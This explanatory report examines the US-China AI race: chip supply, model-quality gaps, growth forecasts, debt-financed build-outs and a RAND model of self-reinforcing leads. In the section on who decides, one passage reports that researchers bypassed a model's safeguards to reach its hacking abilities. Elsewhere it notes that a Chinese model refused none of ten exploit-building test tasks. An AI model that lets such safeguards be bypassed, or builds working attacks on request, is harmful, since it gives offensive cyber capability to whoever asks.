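# Economic advantage and the race to develop general-purpose AI among major powers

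## What is general-purpose AI, and who is competing to build it?

The United States and China are competing to develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and Russia is trying to keep up. All three governments expect AI to make their economies more productive and their armed forces stronger, and each fears what a rival might do with a lead. Companies do most of the development. As of early December 2026, three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models. Chinese firms such as MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek are some months behind, and Russian developers are well behind the Chinese.

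### Terms

These firms build general-purpose AI, which the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) describes as systems that "can do many different tasks", such as writing, coding or translating. Unlike a chess program, a general-purpose model can both draft a contract and look for security holes in a bank's software, which is why finance and defence ministries care about it. Officials use the term widely. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI.

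Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger notion than general-purpose AI. It means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army. Superintelligence is stronger still, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every cognitive task. Much of the argument about AI and national power depends on which of these three a speaker has in mind. People who forecast that AI will add a percentage point to annual growth usually mean general-purpose AI, while those who warn that one state could dominate all others are usually assuming AGI or superintelligence.

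The Trump administration now uses "superintelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general, so NIST, the federal standards agency, has titled a draft guide *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The term "SI" in that title does not imply that superintelligence exists.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

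### From 2017 to the present

The political contest over AI began before general-purpose AI existed. In 2017 AI mostly meant software for a single job, such as recognising faces or playing Go. In April of that year the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage. In July China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. In September Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "ruler of the world".

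China was already gaining in research. Its share of presenters at a leading American AI conference, AAAI, rose from 10% in 2012 to 23% in 2017, while the American share fell from 41% to 34%.

Two events in late 2022 shaped the current contest. In October the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave the public access to a general-purpose model. A year later, governments met at Bletchley Park in Britain to discuss the risks of AI. In January 2025 the little-known Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came close to the best American systems. American technology shares fell sharply. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss at $1 trillion. The same month, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres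 by 2029.

Worry about the technology has grown along with spending on it. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* that the United States and China were still racing to develop stronger models while voicing their own concerns.

### What a frontier model needs

To train a frontier model, a company runs many thousands of chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. This requires chips, electricity, data, skilled people and a great deal of capital, and serving the finished model to customers requires most of them again.

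Chips are the scarcest of these inputs. The American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. These companies design chips but do not make them. A single manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and it does so in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

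A war or blockade around Taiwan would therefore hit American AI directly, but it might hurt China's wider economy more than America's. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the industry, uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to trace where chips go. It estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That figure covers whole economies, and a country's AI companies could fare better or worse than the average.

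Epoch AI estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the usual unit of measure) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

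Ownership of the world's AI compute is as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

China's own chips do not yet make up the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. The site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

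China's strongest input is electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, but Stanford HAI found that data centres in the United States currently use more energy than those of any other region. Companies also need chips to make much use of cheap power.

Data is the input least tied to a territory. Developers anywhere can collect text from the public internet, and a company can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a shortcut called distillation. Skilled people are concentrated in the same two countries as the other inputs. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), drawing on The Economist, puts China and the United States well ahead of other countries in top AI researchers, counted by where they work.

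The United States has much more capital for AI than China. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to *US vs China*, a website that compiles figures from Stanford's index. This comparison overstates the American lead because it leaves out state money, which counts for more in China. But spending by individual firms also shows an American lead. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). All these totals age quickly, since the AI computing capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter doubles about every nine months, by Epoch AI's count.

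### The order of standing in late 2026

American models have led since 2023. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, got similar results in 2026. It places models on a common scale and looks for the older American model that a new Chinese one matches. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

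Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected so strong a Chinese model until early 2027. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) judged K3 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but behind the newest model from each company. The title of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the mood but overstated K3's performance. K3 took first place in a ranking of front-end web code, where people vote for the result they prefer. The Decoder reported that it scored about 39% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test, compared with close to 90% for some American models. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI, also found it significantly weaker than the best American models at cyber tasks.

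By December the gap had widened again. On 8 December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all ten top places in Artificial Analysis's general index, according to the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that models carry out as agents. New American models account for much of the rest. In little more than a month, the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one.

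The measured gap between US and Chinese AI depends a lot on the kind of test. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, a record low, as late as October. *US vs China* gives a similar figure, 2.7 points, from a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Many models now answer everyday questions well, so unfamiliar tasks show the differences between them better. On a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On a private set, which no developer could have trained on, the scores were 42% and 78%.

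Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. The evidence as a whole suggests six to nine months, with nine more likely in December than in July. These comparisons cover only released models, so they exclude any models either side keeps in-house.

Russia is not close to matching the United States or China. Its main developers are Sber, a bank in which the state holds the majority stake, and the search company Yandex, and neither has a model in the December top ten. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, so its results don't show how many months Russia lags behind. Compute gives a rough idea of the gap. Using Epoch AI's database, Dror Poleg calculates that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models as of August 2026, with Russia and every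 other country sharing the small remainder.

### Who decides

In the United States, private companies choose what to build, raise the money and own the results. The government influences their work through export rules, testing, permits and its own purchases, and it can intervene abruptly. Fortune reported that in 2026 the government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and its underlying model, Mythos, after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and reached Mythos's hacking abilities. The government also told OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

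Companies also develop China's models. Gul counts three frontier firms in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Faced with American limits on chips, the Chinese firms have favoured open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, built on technology that DW describes as "good enough". The Chinese state is more involved than the American one. It sets national targets, backs favoured firms and presses civilian companies to share technology with the military. The Russian state is even more closely involved, as the majority owner of one of the country's two main developers.

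No president can slow the development of general-purpose AI simply by ordering it, least of all the US president. A government that wanted a slower pace would have to impose it on companies that are also racing each other.

### Arms race or civilian contest

International relations scholars have long described the fear that drives states in this position as a security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, others feel less safe and respond in kind, so they can all end up less secure even if none meant to attack. American limits on chip exports fit this pattern. Officials in Washington can regard the limits as a precaution, while officials in Beijing see them as an attempt to hold China back. Beijing officials then invest heavily in Chinese chips, which officials in Washington see as another reason for precaution.

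Whether this competition is an arms race is a separate question, and analysts dispute whether the governments are even racing towards the same thing. In an arms race, states build up weapons in response to one another. A missile's value depends on how many the other side has, so if both sides double their stocks, both have spent money without becoming safer. A country that loses a race to develop a civilian technology can still benefit from it, just as countries that invented neither the dynamo nor the light bulb still got electric light.

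The same general-purpose AI model can serve both business and cyberattacks. Ordinary businesses use GLM-5.2 to write software. When CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a web browser's code, it did not refuse any of them.

This overlap makes the security dilemma harder to escape. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and preparations for the two look the same. AI almost fully meets the second condition. Analysts at Epoch AI can estimate the size of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia partly from satellite pictures of its buildings and cooling equipment, but the pictures don't show whether its chips are being used to answer shoppers' questions or to look for weaknesses in another country's power grid.

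## What economic gains do states expect from leading in AI?

Governments expect AI to enrich their countries by helping firms produce more with the same workers, bringing in export income, getting other countries to build on their technical standards, and speeding up scientific discovery. A country needs better or cheaper AI than its competitors to earn export income and influence standards, but mostly doesn't need it to raise productivity, since a factory in Poland can use an American or Chinese model. A government that mainly wants growth therefore has less reason to race than one that wants export income or leverage over other countries.

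### Four sources of gain

Higher productivity, meaning more output per hour of work, is probably the largest of the four gains for most countries. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. The effect on a national economy depends on how many people do that kind of work. If 5% of a country's labour becomes 15% more productive, output rises by about 0.75%.

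Exports benefit both AI developers and their home governments. Training a model costs the same whether ten million people use it or a billion, so foreign customers help pay for the next one. The home government taxes the profits and sometimes takes a share of revenue directly. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Exports can also give a state leverage. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease warn that a rival with a large share of the world AI market could make other countries dependent on it and then use that dependence to apply economic pressure.

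Standards work more slowly. Some are formal, such as the rules that let one company's phone talk to another's network, and firms that own the patents behind them collect royalties. Others are informal. Nvidia released its programming tools, called CUDA, in 2007, and so much AI software now relies on them that a company switching to another maker's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its code. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre treat the spread of a national "tech stack" (chips, data centres, data and technical standards) as a separate race from the one to AGI. They quote David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, who defined winning as having 80% of the world on the American stack. The 80% is arbitrary, but by this kind of test the United States could have the best models in the world and still lose, if most countries found Chinese ones cheaper and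 good enough.

Faster research could matter most in the long run, because once every firm has adopted existing ideas, productivity can keep rising only through new ones. New ideas have become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. AI that does research could make up for the shortage of human researchers. How soon this raises output depends on the field. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, predicts in minutes a structure that might once have taken a laboratory months to find, but a drug based on that structure still has to go through years of trials in patients. A company can use better software the same day. AI research is itself largely software, so gains there may speed up further AI research ("Does an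 early lead in AI last?").

### How wealth becomes power

Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion a year and spend 3% of it, $30 billion, on defence. One grows at 2% a year and the other at 5%. After 24 years, the first produces $1.61 trillion a year and the second $3.23 trillion, twice as much. If both still spend 3% on defence, the first spends $48 billion and the second $97 billion. The second could also match the first's defence budget with 1.5% of its output and spend the other 1.5% on schools or chip factories.

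The Second World War is the usual historical evidence that economic advantage matters. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch cite the economic historian Mark Harrison, who found that Germany and Japan had better forces in the early years but lost to economies that could replace losses and absorb mistakes. American car makers switched to building tanks and aircraft, and the United States produced about two-thirds of everything the Allies needed. Prasad and Welch conclude that the United States must not let China get transformative AI first, because the gap in output could then widen every year.

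Their example supports the claim only for long wars. Industrial scale decided that war because the fighting lasted six years, long enough to build new factories and use what they made. In a six-week war over Taiwan, both sides would fight mostly with what they already had. Total output is also a crude measure of strength. Michael Beckley pointed out in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that China's economy was much larger than Britain's when China lost the First Opium War in 1842, but nearly all of its output went to feeding its own population. Growth from higher productivity, by contrast, leaves a surplus that a state can tax.

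Prasad and Welch also worry about what leaders do when they expect to fall behind. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because they thought their position would only get worse. Prasad and Welch take this as a reason for America to stay well ahead, so that Beijing never sees a brief opportunity. But the same history can support the opposite advice, because if Chinese leaders came to believe that AI was about to double America's growth rate, they would see their position much as Japan's leaders saw theirs.

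### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Political scientists disagree about what kind of technological success creates a growth gap like this. An older school holds that great powers rise by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries while profits there are still high. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner's version, in which a state becomes dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The monopoly profits pay for more research and for armed forces, and latecomers find the best markets taken. On this view, the country that dominates the AI industry will become the dominant power.

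Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks this gets the history wrong. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review in the IMF's magazine, Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that long-run growth comes from adopting a general-purpose technology across many sectors. Such a technology raises productivity in most of an economy, as electricity did. Ding argues that some countries adopt it faster because they train large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians who can fit it to a brewery or a railway, which they can do without having the best scientists.

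Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. He attributes Britain's rise in the first to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, rather than to cotton and steam, which historians often credit. The machinery spread because Britain had plenty of mechanics and millwrights who could build and repair it, while France had distinguished scientists but fewer mechanics. In the second, around 1900, German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes and led in much of chemistry. The United States still pulled ahead by using machine tools to make interchangeable parts for guns, sewing machines, bicycles and then cars, with American colleges training large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the third, the computer revolution, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not,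 because American firms outside electronics adopted computers more widely and American universities trained far more software engineers.

Ding has only three cases, and the outcome of each has other possible explanations. The United States in 1900 had a much larger population than Germany and abundant raw materials. Japan's property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and its workforce soon began to shrink. Ding's cases show fairly convincingly that leading an industry isn't enough to make a country the leading power, but they are weaker evidence that diffusion made the difference.

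For AI, the two theories disagree mainly about time. Electric motors did not supply more than half of American factories' mechanical power until around 1920, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York. If AI takes even half as long to spread, a Chinese lag of six to nine months in model quality matters little, and the winner will be whichever country gets AI into its hospitals, farms and factories. This is why China's policy of pushing adoption ("What do the United States, China and Russia each want from AI?") deserves as much attention as its models. But AI could break the historical pattern, because a model that writes software can do part of its own installation, whereas electricity needed engineers to redesign each factory around it. As models get better at this, a country's supply of technicians matters less and its access to the best models matters more.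 This is the weakest point in Ding's theory, though nobody has yet measured how far the shift has gone.

### How much growth to expect

Serious estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, is at the low end. Acemoglu starts from studies suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy. He estimates that firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those tasks within ten years, and will save about 14.4% of the cost of each. Multiplying the three numbers gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. With the extra investment this would encourage, output would be about 1% higher after ten years, which adds about a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth.

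The inputs date from the time of GPT-4 and are surely too low, since models now take on much longer jobs. The method still works with better inputs. If AI could affect half of all tasks, and firms automated half of those and saved 30% on each, productivity would rise by 7.5% in a decade, or about 0.7 points a year. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs made more generous assumptions in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). They supposed that AI could take over about a quarter of current work and that most displaced workers would find other jobs, and concluded that American productivity could grow by an extra 1.5 points a year for ten years.

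CNAS reports that some leaders of AI companies expect economic growth of 10–20% a year. Acemoglu's formula doesn't produce that rate with any plausible numbers. Growth that fast requires assuming that AI replaces nearly all human work, with robots doing the physical work. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu explain the mechanism in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). Today a country that doubles its machines without doubling its workers gets less than double the output, because the number of workers limits production. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, the country can double its machines and its labor together, which doubles output, and then use the larger output to build more of both.

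The disagreement is mainly about how much the work AI can't do will limit growth. Suppose every product in an economy needs equal amounts of two kinds of work, say planning and construction. If AI made planning free and all the planners became builders, output would double and then stop growing, because construction would limit it. Spread over 20 years, that doubling is about 3.5% of extra growth a year, which is very fast by normal standards but far below 10%. CNAS notes that economists who expect smaller gains than the AI companies do point to limits of this sort, such as how fast anyone can build chip plants and data centres, and to the slow adoption of earlier technologies.

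These estimates have very different implications for the balance of power. The table shows how long the AI leader would need to become twice as large as a rival that grows at 2% a year and gets no benefit from AI.

| Leader's annual growth | Basis | Years until the leader is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | Acemoglu's estimate | about 700 |
| 3.5% | Goldman Sachs's estimate | about 47 |
| 5% | The worked example above | 24 |
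| 10% | Low end of the AI companies' range | about 9 |
| 20% | High end of the AI companies' range | about 4 |

Neither Acemoglu nor Goldman Sachs forecasts beyond ten years, so the first two rows only give a sense of scale. A rival would also gain something. If it captured half of the Goldman Sachs gain by using the same technology, the 47 years would become about 95. The economic case for racing is therefore weak if it rests on moderate growth. It is strong only for someone who expects close to full automation and expects to keep the benefits from spreading.

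### What the 2026 figures show

On the surface, the American economy seems to prove the optimists right. It grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% over the three months, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate of the annual rate was 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and to stronger business investment driven by software and the AI build-out.

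US business investment grew at a 12.7% annual rate on the first estimate, the fastest since 2020, and spending on computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). But this growth comes from building AI, and any large construction boom would produce growth of this kind. The forecasts above concern growth from using AI. A country can get a great deal of growth from building AI for several years before it finds out whether using AI will also produce growth.

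The build-out also adds less to American output than its size suggests, because some of the equipment is imported. When a company in Virginia buys a $1 million server made in Asia, investment and imports both go up by $1 million, and the two cancel out in GDP. Only what Americans add, such as the building, the wiring and the software, counts. Rainey notes that imports of chips and other AI goods reduced growth in the third quarter. *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged* (Batten, 2026) reports that trade took 1.1 percentage points off the growth rate in the second quarter.

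Growth in a single quarter is also a poor guide. In August, Batten reported second-quarter growth of 1.5%, but the official figure is now 2.2%, so revisions can be as large as the AI effect economists are looking for. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9% growth for the fourth quarter. In Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026), Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, says 4.3% growth probably won't last and expects AI investment to slow in 2027.

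Productivity, or output per hour, is the better test because it should rise if AI is helping people to work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, then raised the estimate to 2.4% on 8 December, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The average since 1947 is 2.2%. So four years after ChatGPT's release, and after the largest investment boom in a generation, American productivity is growing at about its normal post-war rate.

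More hopefully, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, with no increase in hours worked. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but that improvement started three years before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of it. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year. Companies may also still be paying to reorganise around AI, which lowers measured productivity at first. The data do show that growth of 10–20% hasn't begun, but they are too coarse to tell whether Acemoglu's or Goldman Sachs's estimate is closer, because the two differ by less than 1.5 percentage points.

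Company finances are also mixed. CNAS observes that chip companies have already earned a lot from the boom, while makers of models and applications still face basic questions about how to become profitable. Nvidia made $73 billion in profit on $131 billion of sales in the year to January 2025. OpenAI's revenue rose from about $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025, according to press reports, but it still spent billions more than it took in. A government that counts on future AI profits is betting that customers, who clearly want the product, will pay enough to cover the cost of building it.

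### Who gets the money

So far, owners of companies have done much better than workers. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that American corporate earnings rose 23% in the year to the third quarter, while the economy grew 6% before adjusting for inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation over the same year, less than a third as much as productivity. Workers received 52.7% of business output as pay and benefits, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

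AI is only part of the reason workers' share of income is falling, because the decline began in about 2000. Some corporate profit may be temporary, because a chip company counts a sale as income immediately while its customer spreads the cost over several years. An investment boom therefore raises total profits for as long as it continues.

The government's share of the gains matters most for national power, but the US tax system limits it. The federal government collects about half its revenue from personal income tax, a third from payroll taxes and only about a tenth from corporate tax. When income moves from wages to profits, the government usually collects less on each dollar. Since 2025 companies have also been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, so the firms that spend most on AI can put off much of their tax. In the worked example, the faster-growing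 country's economy was twice the size of its rival's, so it could spend twice as much on defence by spending the same share of output. If its government could raise only half that share, its defence spending would be no higher than its rival's.

States can also collect a share of the gains by owning stock in companies, as the US government has done since it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, or by taxing profits and capital more heavily. Both are harder when a government believes its security depends on the companies it wants to collect from. CNAS similarly argues that if one AI provider gained so much market power that it became too big to fail, Washington would lose much of its ability to make that provider serve national security.

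### Growth on borrowed money

Much AI spending now relies on debt. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government. The big cloud companies' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion, and many are held in separate legal entities, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who would have to pay.

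The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy the company's chips. If one firm in such a loop runs short of money, its suppliers and lenders soon do too. The Bank credits AI investment with supporting world growth, says recent market falls did little damage beyond the markets where they began, and isn't forecasting a crash. But *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had already noted "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains" in July.

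The warning matters for a government that has built its national strategy on this spending, because investors can stop the race on their own. The American lead in compute depends on bondholders continuing to believe in AI revenues that have yet to arrive, and they could change their minds within a month for reasons unrelated to China. A sharp market fall would also cut tax receipts just as the companies asked for help, and officials who had called AI vital to national security would find it hard to refuse.

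The boom has a cost even if it never ends badly. The Bank thinks that AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. Countries with no leading AI company would pay these higher rates too. Investors hold roughly $30 trillion of US federal debt, so each extra tenth of a percentage point would eventually cost the government about $30 billion a year. The boom may already be hurting American home builders. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, which Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, attributes to high mortgage rates and Rainey attributes to competition from data centres.

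Defenders of the spending often compare it to Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, which ruined many investors but left the country with a railway network. The comparison holds for the money spent on power lines, substations, buildings and trained engineers, which all last for decades. But much of the money goes to AI chips, which cloud companies write off over about five or six years and which newer chips can make uneconomic sooner. If the money ran out in 2027, most of the computing power that the United States had bought with it would be obsolete by the early 2030s.

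## Does an early lead in AI last?

An early lead in AI lasts if the leader can use it to improve faster than rivals can copy. Chinese models have trailed American ones by roughly seven months since 2023. The gap could widen if AI comes to do most AI research, because the country with the best models would then also have the best researchers. In 2026 the leading American companies reported the first solid signs of a shift toward AI doing this research, while the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale.

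### How a lead could grow

A first-mover advantage, the extra gain from developing a technology before a rival does, normally fades as others copy the technology. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when such a lead would grow instead. Sytsma calls the lead a decisive economic advantage if it reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter. A decisive strategic advantage is stronger because it would let its holder dominate all other states ("What military advantage do states expect, and why is it hard to separate from the economic one?").

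Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have for running it. Each gap tends to shrink if left alone, because the follower copies the leader's methods, the leader runs out of new users, and the follower builds its own data centres.

A lead in AI can grow if the leader's models do AI research, because better models find the next improvement sooner. A large lead then grows faster than a small one. Having more customers can also widen a lead. A company whose coding agent has ten times as many customers as its rival's sees far more of the agent's mistakes and can fix more of them, and a better agent attracts more customers. The leader can also spend its extra income on data centres, which let it run more AI and earn still more.

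### The condition for a widening gap

Sytsma works out how strong the effect of use has to be. In the model, the technology gap changes each year by λx times its own size plus β times the deployment gap. The deployment gap changes by λz times its own size plus ρ times the technology gap. So β measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and ρ measures how much better technology widens use. The two λs are negative when leads fade on their own. A λx of −0.2, for instance, would halve a technology lead in about three and a half years. If there are enough chips and AI does not improve itself, the gap widens when

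βρ > λxλz

For a lead to grow, the gaps in technology and deployment must reinforce each other faster than they fade. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, β and ρ, which measure the reinforcement, are both 0.9, and both λs, which measure the fading, are −0.2. The gaps widen because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81, while 0.2 × 0.2 is only 0.04. Sytsma's equations imply that a country 10% ahead in both technology and deployment would be 21% ahead after a year, about 46% after two and more than 110% after three. In another scenario, where AI progress has stalled, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The lead halves roughly every four years because 0.05 × 0.1 is 0.005, well below 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625.

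Chip shortages change the result. A leader without spare chips can't turn extra demand into extra use, so its lead depends on how quickly it turns income into new hardware. In Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario, βρ (0.08) exceeds λxλz (0.0225), so the gap would widen if chips were plentiful. The gap stays bounded because the leader doesn't reinvest enough to escape the shortage. If the leader reinvested more, the same shortage could become a barrier to a poorer follower, which could not afford to match its spending.

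In Sytsma's model, the leader starts ahead in technology, deployment and hardware, which may not be the case for either the United States or China. JPMorganChase sees the United States as betting on the best models and China as betting on adoption. With β and ρ at 0.9, an American lead in technology and an equal Chinese lead in deployment would cancel out within a few years. If China's lead were larger, China would end up ahead in both technology and deployment.

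### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The two economies converged in about 20% of the runs. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. Self-improving AI was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and those runs took about ten years on average to reach it.

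The remaining runs, a little over a quarter, also count as decisive economic advantages because the gap was widening. But after 20 years, the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. The United States already leads Japan by more than that, so "decisive" overstates the advantage in these runs.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its building of data centres. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower gets other countries to limit their use of the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold for the rest of the 20 years, counting only runs in which the gap would otherwise have reached that level.

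| Policy | Strength | Success with self-improving AI | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Against self-improving AI, even strong denial delayed the 100-fold gap by only about 1.3 years on average when it didn't prevent the gap entirely. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial that began while the gap was still small succeeded about a quarter of the time. The last column is less certain because it rests on only about 80 runs.

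It is also hard to see how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could carry out such a policy. China cannot stop TSMC from making Nvidia's chips without a war or a blockade. Sytsma tested a follower restricting a leader, so we can't infer from the results whether American export controls, where the leader restricts the follower, can preserve a lead.

### How much depends on the assumptions

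The headline results depend heavily on how often Sytsma's random draws include self-improving AI. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make technological progress self-reinforcing and cover five eighths of that range, although Sytsma acknowledges that they have no historical precedent.

Sytsma's counts can be split by whether a run had self-improving AI. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had it, and 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, about 5% reached that gap and more than half converged. Someone who puts the chance of self-improving AI at 20% would therefore expect a 100-fold gap in about 20% of cases and convergence in about 45%. The model gives good reason to think that self-improvement would matter enormously if it happened, but it doesn't estimate how likely self-improvement is.

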